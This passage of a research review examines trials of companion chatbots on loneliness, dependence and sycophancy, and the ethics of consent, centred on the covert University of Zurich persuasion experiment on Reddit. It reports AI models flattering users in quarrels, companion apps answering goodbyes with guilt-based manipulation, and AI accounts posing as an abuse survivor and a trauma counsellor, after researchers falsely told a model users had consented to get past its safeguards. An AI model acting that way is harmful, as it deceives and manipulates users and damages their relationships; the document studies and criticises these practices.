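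Even a successful replication would not show that AI had made these people lonelier. Someone who gives up a tool they have relied on for two years suddenly needs other people's help, and may gain more contact this way than they lost as they gradually took up the tool.

### How the trials fit with year-long surveys

Companion chatbots tend to look worse in surveys that follow people for a year. In Folk and Dunn's survey, people who increased their social use of chatbots felt more emotionally isolated later. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who were intensive users a year later spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing.

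The survey cannot establish the order of these events, because all three later measurements came from the same questionnaire. People may have seen less of their friends because they were talking to characters, or started talking to characters because their friends had moved away. Intensive use at the start predicted lower wellbeing a year later only indirectly, through continued use, and the link was very weak (about 0.03 SD). Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes likewise found, in a one-off survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, which was more closely related to factors such as a small social network and neuroticism.

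The trials and surveys conflict less than they seem to. By the formula from earlier, a trial would need about 17,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.03 SD, so even if the link Zhang and colleagues found were entirely causal, every trial described here would probably have missed it. The time scales also differ. Hedrih (2026) notes that Folk and Dunn's surveys were four months apart, longer than any of the wellbeing trials lasted. A chatbot could comfort people each evening, as De Freitas and colleagues found, and still slowly reduce the time they spend with friends. A trial that measured loneliness straight after a conversation would then show a benefit, a trial lasting a few weeks would show little, and a year-long survey would show a small harm.

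Alternatively, people may turn to chatbots when their lives are already getting lonelier, in which case the surveys do not show harm. Both explanations fit the existing data. The trials and surveys also studied different people, since most of the trials recruited volunteers to chat for a few minutes a day, while the Character.AI users had sought out companions themselves.

To tell the two accounts apart, researchers could recruit people who already use a companion chatbot heavily and randomly assign half of them to cut down for six months. They would need to ask how lonely people feel just after a conversation as well as how lonely they are in general. If chatbots displace friends, the people who cut down should miss the comfort at first, then see more of other people and end up less lonely. If loneliness causes the heavy use, cutting down should leave them as lonely as before, or lonelier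 because they would have lost something that helped.

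## Effects on dependence and on relationships with people

Some heavy users might struggle to cut down on a chatbot even if they no longer enjoyed it much. Psychologists who study addiction separate *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the urge to have it again. People usually want more of what they enjoy, but in addiction the urge can persist after the pleasure fades, as when a gambler feels driven to keep playing a machine that stopped being fun years ago. Researchers therefore treat a growing gap between liking and wanting as an early sign of dependence.

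A gap between liking and wanting isn't always a bad sign. In a long marriage, excitement often fades while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a healthy attachment also benefits the person. They designed their month-long trial to measure liking, wanting and benefit together.

### A month with a friendlier or more distant chatbot

The team randomly assigned three things for each of the 2,028 British participants. The first was which of five versions of the chatbot they used, ranging from very distant to very friendly, which the team set with a steering vector. The friendlier versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user. The second was whether participants discussed their own health, career and relationships or debates about UK policy. The third was whether the chatbot had summaries of their earlier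 conversations or started afresh each day.

The team tracked liking by asking participants after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. It tracked wanting by asking them each Friday how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, which it calls separation distress. The 1,506 people in the team's other trial had only one session each.

| Outcome (0 to 100) | Friendlier minus more distant chatbots | Over the month |
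|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | No clear difference | Gap did not change |
| Sad when the week's conversations end | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with friendlier chatbots |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with friendlier chatbots |
| Likely to seek AI company in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Gap did not clearly change |

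The gap in engagement shrank from both sides. Participants grew slightly bored with the friendlier chatbots and slowly warmed to the distant ones.

Separation distress rose by about two points a week, mostly in the final week. This rise is hard to interpret because the last Friday was the only time participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, and it was also the end of a paid task. But every group faced both, so neither explains why people with friendlier chatbots were six points sadder.

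Like engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship peaked with the moderately friendly version, and the friendliest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human. The pattern also differs from most addictions, in which a larger dose usually deepens dependence.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for the time this took, but 44% chose to do it. They had reported much more separation distress than those who left without saying goodbye (66 points against 36). However, goodbyes were also common among people with the most distant chatbot, so the friendlier versions as a group did not produce significantly more of them. Some people probably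 said goodbye out of politeness, since many people say "please" and "thank you" to machines.

The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. That fits with growing attachment, but people were not randomly assigned between the trials, and those willing to sign up for a month of daily conversations may already have been more likely to get attached.

The friendlier chatbots lifted people's mood slightly more during a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. They made no clear difference to emotional or social health. People assigned to talk about their own lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) than people assigned to debate policy. Those who debated policy did better than the single-session group, while those who talked about themselves did about the same, so personal conversations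 may have failed to help rather than caused harm. The comparison with the single-session group was also not randomised.

Memory had little effect. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but they did not enjoy it more or feel better as a result. Participants thought the friendlier chatbots remembered more, even without memory.

### One extra case for every 23 people

Averages can hide a minority who respond badly, so the team also estimated whether each person's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month.

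| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues read the 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. The odds of this pattern were 1.28 times as high with friendlier chatbots as with more distant ones. To see what that means in people, one needs to know how common the pattern was with the distant chatbots. The team's figures imply about 21%. The odds were then

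0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266,

and with friendlier chatbots they were

0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.

Turning these odds back into a share gives 0.340 / 1.340, or about 25.4%. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 / 0.044 is about 23, which epidemiologists call the *number needed to harm*. This means that for every 23 people given a friendlier chatbot instead of a distant one, one more would show the pattern. For people who had both a friendlier chatbot and personal topics, compared with people who had neither, the number was 11.

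The figure of 23 is imprecise. The team reports a one-sided p-value of 0.025, which implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 1.0 to 1.6. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from no extra cases to one for every 11 people.

It is also unclear how much evidence of dependence this pattern provides. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking fell from 80 to 78 while their sadness rose from 20 to 22 would count. Friendlier chatbots started with higher ratings, so their ratings had more room to fall. That alone would put more of their users in the bottom row of the table.

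Liking fell for 41% of participants and separation distress rose for 68%. If these changes were unrelated, 28% of participants would show both, which is more than the 23.0% who did. In this trial, liking and wanting mostly moved together. About a fifth of the people with distant chatbots also showed both changes, so the randomised comparison between friendlier and more distant chatbots is better evidence of a problem than the overall share.

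### Sycophancy and quarrels

A chatbot's advice can also affect relationships, and people often ask for advice about a quarrel after telling only their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

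The team then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o. After eight rounds of messages, people who had talked to the sycophantic version were more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

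In a separate experiment, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Some were told that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less, but its approval swayed them just as much.

These effects show the difference between a flattering chatbot and a critical one, which is larger than the effect of flattery alone. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the critical chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the one-point gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

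Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who used the sycophantic version were no more likely to blame the other person than those who used the neutral one, and no worse at seeing that person's point of view. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so both findings can hold. But the contrast suggests that the critical chatbot accounts for a good part of the effect in the earlier experiment.

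### Three weeks of agreement

In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, choosing topics on which a chatbot's agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent no less time with others. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

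The team's explanation is that being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. Among those who used the sycophantic one, the gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, though the researchers did not randomise how understood people felt. A one-off experiment with 592 people also fits this explanation. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot about a problem, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it. They also felt less need to discuss it further.

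The result on satisfaction needs a second trial before anyone relies on it. The team had registered satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure, and of the trial's four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from AI differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. The group without AI did not take the surveys that measured satisfaction, so the trial can't show whether sycophancy made people less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot, or whether talking to a neutral chatbot made them more satisfied.

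In another experiment, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Each trial conversation lasted only three turns, so the experiment measured first impressions.

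### Whom people turn to next

Someone who would rather talk to a friend may use a chatbot at two in the morning because their friends are asleep. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger, then assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their answer. The final analysis covered 944 people.

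People rated the AI clearly better than the stranger only if they had asked for an AI. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had asked for an AI, so the difference in ratings seems to come from how people received the replies.

Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again. But they also report what each group had wanted beforehand, which changes how the difference should be interpreted.

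| Assigned to | Wanted an AI before | Would choose an AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap comes from the second row. The share of people choosing AI rose by about two percentage points after they talked to an AI and fell by about 17 after they talked to a stranger. Participants had feared that a stranger would judge them, but found that strangers did so much less than they expected. The experiment had no group without a conversation, so nobody knows how answers would have changed anyway. The assignment was also not purely random, because the software moved people to the AI if it couldn't find them a partner within three minutes. Still, the experiment is at least as good evidence that a short talk with a person draws people towards other people as it is that AI draws them away.

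Shi and colleagues also reanalysed the 28-day ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. At the start and end of the trial, the 981 participants said whether they would discuss personal issues with an AI, a person or both. The share who would talk to an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would talk to a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a person |
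|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The preference for AI rose only among people who could talk about themselves, so general familiarity with chatbots is unlikely to explain the rise. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) calls this trial the most direct evidence that emotional support from AI is path-dependent, meaning that using it once makes people more likely to choose it again.

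However, the problem with this comparison is that 31.6% of the personal group already favoured AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. With about 330 people in each group, random assignment would very rarely produce a difference that large. The analysis included only about half of those who took the first survey, and people who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to abandon the personal conversations. The team adjusted for initial preferences, but those who stayed may also have been more open to changing their minds.

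*Tailored to you*, a trial by Akbulut, Breuch, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested whether people feel closer to a chatbot that has information about them. For five days, 992 people talked to one of three chatbots about their personal relationships. One remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and the third had no information about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but neither the memory nor the profile increased this effect. Like the finding on memory in the British trial, this suggests that repeated contact matters more than personalisation.

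After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. The team reports that comfort with asking people fell among participants whose chatbot had a memory or had no information about them, but not among those whose chatbot had a profile of them. The team suggests that a chatbot using a profile feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. This is a guess made after seeing the results, and it doesn't explain why a chatbot with no information should have the same effect as one with a memory. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the fall could also have another cause, such as spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

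The effect of personalisation is hard to isolate. After the first session, when the chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on, people in the memory group were already less inclined to follow its advice than people whose chatbot had no information about them. The instructions for personalising replies may themselves have changed the chatbot's manner.

### Is this dependence?

Dependence in the clinical sense means continuing to pursue something although it damages one's health or livelihood, and none of these trials observed that. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes at set times, for pay, so they had little opportunity to lose control of their use. Cheng and colleagues put "dependence" in their title, but their evidence for it is that people trusted the chatbot more and said they would use it again, which people also say of services that help them.

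Other evidence is also a reason not to diagnose dependence quickly. ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks did not show the clear worsening in emotional state that one would expect with withdrawal, although that trial probably missed the most attached users. De Freitas notes that in the three-week comparison of Replika with word games, the word games proved more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later. Without the word games as a comparison, researchers might have taken any lingering habit as a sign that companions are addictive.

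The questionnaires may not measure what people mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults whether they considered themselves dependent on AI and gave them items from existing scales. Even those who said they were dependent tended not to endorse the items. Their median answer to a statement about always needing chatbots to be available was 2.5 out of 5. If people who feel dependent score this low, a rise of a few points on such a scale is hard to interpret.

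A small rise in average attachment could still matter if it comes with a proportionally larger rise in the number of people with extreme scores. Suppose scores on an attachment scale follow a bell curve and dependence means scoring more than three standard deviations above the current average. About 1,350 people in a million would then be dependent. If friendlier chatbots raised everyone's score by 0.2 SD, the number would be about 2,560, nearly twice as many. But this assumes that clinical dependence is the far end of ordinary attachment and that a chatbot affects everyone equally. Dependence may instead arise in a few vulnerable people for reasons that have little to do with average attachment, in which case a trial of the general population could overstate or understate the danger.

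A better test would give people free access to a chatbot after the paid weeks and record how much they used it, whether they could cut down when they tried, and whether they gave up sleep, work or time with friends. Kirk and colleagues' results are a good reason to run such a trial, because participants came to want the chatbot more without any measurable benefit, but the results don't show that one user in four is becoming addicted.

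### What this means for training on ratings

The results also show what developers select for when they train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations. In the British trial, the friendlier chatbots' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4, so a developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated their lasting appeal almost threefold. The developer could not have learned from either the early or the late ratings that the friendlier versions did not improve people's health, or that their users were sadder to lose them.

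Engagement and attachment peaked at the same level of friendliness, so a company that trained only for engagement could produce the version that creates the most attachment without intending to. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on short-term preferences may be why newer models are friendlier. Companies may also have given them warmer personalities on purpose. None of these trials trained a model on user ratings to see how it would change.

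Developers could instead ask users how helpful they find a chatbot. Participants in the British trial did not find friendlier chatbots any more helpful, so helpfulness ratings would not have favoured friendliness. But Ibrahim's participants did find the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, so these ratings would still favour flattery. Time spent is probably a worse guide than the answers to either question. De Freitas cites an audit in which five of six companion apps answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, and these messages kept people talking.

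Collecting ratings after several weeks would reduce the bias but not remove it, since people still preferred the friendlier chatbots at the end of the month. Letting users pick a style would not remove it either, because many chose the sycophantic chatbot when they could compare all three. To find out how a chatbot affects people's relationships, a developer would have to ask users about them, for example whether someone who came for advice about a quarrel has since made up with the other person.

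## Consent, and experiments run without it

A company that asks its users whether they have made up with a friend is doing research on people, which normally starts with getting their consent.

### What people need to know before they agree

US federal rules, published in HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), require researchers to tell people whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. This includes the study's purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks. Researchers must present the key points first.

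People in a chatbot trial should know that they will be talking to an AI. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), which describes software for running such studies, includes sample wording for this disclosure and for a warning that the AI's answers may be inaccurate or inappropriate.

People should also know how the trial might change them. The consent form for a drug trial lists side effects. In a trial of an AI assistant, these might include a changed opinion, attachment to the chatbot or less satisfaction with their friends. A frank warning doesn't necessarily deter people. Before the interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), researchers warned participants that they might see emotionally manipulative chatbot behaviour and told them they could skip any example. Two of the 36 people who enrolled withdrew, but nobody who took part skipped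 an example.

Consent also involves who will read the conversations. People reveal more in a chat than in a questionnaire because they can type anything. Simple Chat stores every message exactly as typed, so a diagnosis or a friend's name reaches the researchers' database and the company that provides the model. Researchers can limit this by letting people choose what to share. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of what AI can infer from people's old ChatGPT conversations, participants picked which conversations to include, and the researchers processed only those.

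Finally, people must be free to leave at any time without penalty. This can be harder than it sounds in a companionship trial, because anyone who leaves also loses the chatbot. A form for a month-long trial using a commercial model might begin:

> For four weeks you will talk to an AI, not a person. We want to know how its personality affects people, and we won't tell you which version you have. In an earlier study, some people became attached to the chatbot and were sad when the study ended. Our team and the company that runs the AI may be able to read everything you type, so we ask you not to use real names. You can stop on any day and keep the money you have earned. If you ask us to, we will delete our copy of your conversations.

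### Why accepting the terms of service is not enough

Accepting a company's terms of service is a poor substitute for consent to an experiment, though a company might argue that it is enough. The terms describe a product and can't explain the risks of an experiment that nobody has designed yet. People should be no worse off for turning down a study, but users who reject the terms lose the product. The terms also often limit the company's liability, and the federal rules forbid consent forms that make people give up legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence.

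The rules allow people to give broad consent, a general agreement to future studies that researchers haven't yet specified, but only for storing and reusing identifiable information and biological samples. Users could give broad consent to a later analysis of their old conversations, but not to a company changing their chatbot's personality to see how they react.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

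The best-known covert experiment with AI took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, and violated the platform's terms. People on the forum post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on Reddit from accounts that seemed to belong to people. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the team started with 34 accounts, but 21 of them were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from other users.

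*Can AI Change Your View?*, an unsigned draft, reports that the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. AI models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best, and an account posted it.

| What the AI had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| The post and a profile of its author | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
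| The post, plus training on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters, for comparison | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

To build the profiles, a model read each author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, accuses the researchers of lying to the model to get around its ethical safeguards.

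The AI accounts also posted invented personal experiences. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another posed as a trauma counsellor. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes others that posed as a Black man criticising Black Lives Matter and as a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

The researchers had submitted their plan to a university ethics committee in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers didn't follow it. They still wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study. The forum's moderators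 add in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

In March 2025 the researchers told the moderators about the experiment and apologised for breaking the forum's rules. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to review its approval process, apologise publicly and advise against publication. The committee's chair replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, and that in future the committee would coordinate with communities before such experiments. But the university argued that the risks were minimal and that the project "yields important insights", so suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April.

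Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they offered the forum a "full and deeply felt apology" and permanently stopped using the data. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) quotes a message in which one researcher reported receiving dozens of death threats.

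The university later told Swissinfo, the Swiss broadcaster's news site, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its staff or students took part (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). If so, the university was not supervising the study while it ran, and its warning went to someone who no longer worked there. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation at that point. The experiment has still entered the research literature, through *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a paper on the AI accounts' persuasive tactics.

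### Would a US board have waived consent?

US rules did not govern this study, but they are specific enough to test it against. They allow a review board to waive consent only if a study meets all five of the following conditions.

1. The study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning that any harm is no likelier or greater than in daily life or a routine examination. Forum members meet liars and hostile arguments all the time, so the researchers could say that they added little. However, UNMC's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization*, a policy of the University of Nebraska Medical Center, interprets "daily life" as the life of an average person, not of the participant. That weakens the argument, since most people don't spend their days debating strangers online.

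2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver. The answer depends on how one defines the study. If the question is how persuasive AI is, researchers can recruit volunteers. If it is how people respond when they don't suspect an experiment, asking them first would defeat the purpose. A board that accepts the narrower question has almost accepted the waiver already, so it should ask whether the narrower question is worth answering.

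3. If the study uses identifiable private information, the researchers could not practicably use it in a form that doesn't identify people. A board would first have to decide whether public posts under a pseudonym count as private and identifiable. If they do, the team could defend linking posts to accounts in the treatment that used profiles, but it had no need for profiles in the other two.

4. The waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare. The forum's rules gave its members good reason to expect that they were talking to people. The experiment took that choice away from them, and some confided in or argued with a supposed victim of abuse who did not exist.

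5. Whenever appropriate, people receive relevant information afterwards. The researchers planned to inform the forum once the experiment was over, so this is the condition they came closest to meeting.

A board would probably have refused, mainly because of the invented identities. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst uses similar tests and says the study would probably not have counted as low-risk because the AI posed as a trauma therapist. She admits she might not have foreseen the impersonation if she had been on the committee. A board can deal with that problem by setting limits in advance, such as requiring the researchers to forbid the AI from claiming any personal experience.

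Hurst would also require researchers to let people withdraw their data after learning about the study, and to get permission from whoever is responsible for the community (on Reddit, the moderators), as they would from a school before studying its pupils. The US conditions include neither requirement.

### Was the harm small, and did the public need to know?

The researchers said that they reviewed every comment, that none argued for harmful positions, and that people on this forum ask others to challenge their views. They added that their accounts posted 10 to 15 times a day on a forum with 7,000 daily posts.

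The last figure is a poor measure of harm to individuals, because each comment was a direct reply to someone's post. The team replied to 1,061 posts, and each poster might have spent time answering a machine. The review may also have been less protective than it sounds, because the researchers' plan, as quoted by Munger, allowed them to check a comment "before or shortly after" posting it. People could therefore have read a harmful comment before anyone removed it.

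Many forum members were upset when they found out about the experiment. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had joined the forum because it seemed a safe place to exchange ideas, told the Washington Post that he felt violated. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities, cites the members' reactions as evidence of harm. It is hard to tell how much of this harm came from the comments and how much from learning about them. Keeping the experiment secret permanently would have avoided the distress but also denied people the chance to object.

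The researchers also justified the study by the importance of its subject. Propagandists can run such accounts without asking anyone, so platforms and the public need to know how well the accounts work. Angeliki Kerasidou, an Oxford bioethicist, accepts that high social value can sometimes justify deception, but she argues that researchers should involve the communities they study when planning the work.

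Social value also depends on whether a study can answer its question, and this one had serious weaknesses. The researchers reported that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but they didn't randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters. The AI accounts replied quickly, chose the best of 16 drafts and could invent any life story that suited the argument, while many of the human commenters probably put in much less effort.

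The team also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. This could have greatly exaggerated the AI's advantage. Munger argues that it could explain the entire effect if the AI's most persuasive comments were on the posts that survived, but that seems too strong. If the three groups were about the same size, the comments earned roughly 70 deltas, and 70 out of 1,061 is 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

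Profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, produced no clear benefit. The success rate was 18.0% with profiling and 16.8% without it, and with about 160 posts in each group, the margin of error on that difference is around eight percentage points either way. The much larger British trials by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which used paid volunteers, also found that personalisation added little.

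The moderators argued that publishing the results would encourage more covert experiments, while the university thought suppressing useful findings would waste them. Refusing to publish may be one of the few penalties that would deter the next team, because academics' careers depend on publications, though it doesn't undo the harm to participants. The draft had already circulated, so withholding the paper deprived the public of less than it otherwise might have.

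### Could researchers have learned the same thing with consent?

The researchers argued that "an unaware setting was necessary", because people behave differently when they know that someone is trying to persuade them. This argument has some merit. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

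So a trial that discloses the AI can produce a different result from one that hides it. In Tomaino's studies, concealing the AI made it less persuasive. If the same holds on Reddit, trials with openly labelled chatbots would overstate the danger from hidden ones. The Zurich team wanted people not to know they were talking to an AI, and Tomaino achieved this with people who were taking part in a study.

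*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 19,000 conversations involving 6,923 people. Participants agreed to take part but weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when these experts researched the issues in advance and could win £1,000. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. The study provides much better evidence on whether AI can out-argue people than the Reddit experiment does, because its human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try.

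Another option is to use existing discussions. The moderators point out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum. With this method, nobody takes part without agreeing to, but the original posters never see the AI's replies, so the test can't show whether those replies would change their minds.

Even with these methods, volunteers know they are in a study of some kind, which may change how they behave. A field experiment can reduce this problem. In the basic income trial, voters used a chatbot for weeks, knowing that they might see persuasive material at some point. Researchers could run a similar trial on a forum by inviting members to sign up for six months in which some replies to their posts might come from an AI. The people who signed up might be more trusting than average, or more alert to AI. Other members would also read the replies, so the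 moderators would have to agree too.

The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, but that they would have refused this experiment. The team would then have had to find another forum or build one, which would have cost more and produced less realistic results.

Only a covert experiment can measure how people respond when they have no reason to suspect an experiment. It can also show whether they notice the AI. The Zurich team reported that no user ever raised the possibility that an AI was involved, though the early bans suggest that automated systems were better than users at spotting the accounts. The finding about users is real but narrow, and the team didn't need the AI to pose as a rape survivor to obtain it.

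### People affected without taking part

A person can agree to use AI to help someone who hasn't consented to it. In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the mental health service Koko, announced on Twitter that the service had used GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. Koko's users send each other messages of encouragement, and for a short time those writing the messages could ask the AI for a draft, then edit it or send it unchanged. Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages higher than ones people wrote alone, but that the approach stopped working once people learned a machine had helped, because simulated empathy felt empty.

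Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that his wording had misled them, and that helpers chose whether to use the AI and recipients saw a label when a bot had helped with a message. Even on his account, recipients found out only when a message arrived, so the label disclosed the AI's use but did not obtain their consent. Someone in distress may also not be in a good position to turn help down. The ratings are weak evidence that the AI improved the messages, because the helpers decided when to use it.

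On Reddit, people who never posted also read the AI's comments, including one accusing members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A loss of trust would harm even members who never interacted with the AI accounts. The volunteer moderators spent more than a month dealing with the researchers and the university. According to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, protecting online communities from bots still depends on people like them.

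The US conditions for waiving consent make no clear provision for harm to a community, because they concern the risks, rights and welfare of the people being studied. A review board could find the risk to each person minimal and approve an experiment that damaged a forum with millions of members. Asking the moderators first gives someone a chance to object on the forum's behalf, although moderators can't speak for every member.

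Even when every participant consents, a trial also affects people outside it. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually describe someone else, and may mention that person's name, health or affairs. Under US rules, someone can count as a research subject if researchers obtain and study identifiable private information about them, even without contacting them. Seeking consent from every friend a participant mentions would be absurd, and contacting them would reveal what the participant had said. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) cites work by Lovato and colleagues on "distributed consent", in which people on a social network can make their consent depend on whether their contacts also agree. That could work for data from a social network, where connections are recorded, but not for private chats about other people.

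Researchers can reduce the privacy risk by asking participants to use invented names and by removing any real ones before storing the conversations, but these steps don't address what participants do afterwards. In the experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to apologise than those who used a critical one. The people on the other side of those conflicts had not agreed to take part and could not withdraw. Debriefing can help them only indirectly, by telling participants, before they decide what to do about the conflict, that the chatbot was designed to agree with them.

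## Hiding a study's purpose from people who agreed to take part

Most people in chatbot trials have agreed to take part, unlike the Reddit users in the University of Zurich experiment. But they often don't know exactly what the researchers are testing. Researchers may leave out their hypothesis, conceal that the chatbot has a goal, or tell participants something false.

Leaving out the hypothesis is the mildest of these practices. Researchers can explain in the consent form that a study is about how a chatbot's personality affects people without mentioning their expectation that friendly versions will create attachment. This reduces demand effects, and participants still know roughly what will happen to them. Few people would refuse to take part because of the result the researchers expect.

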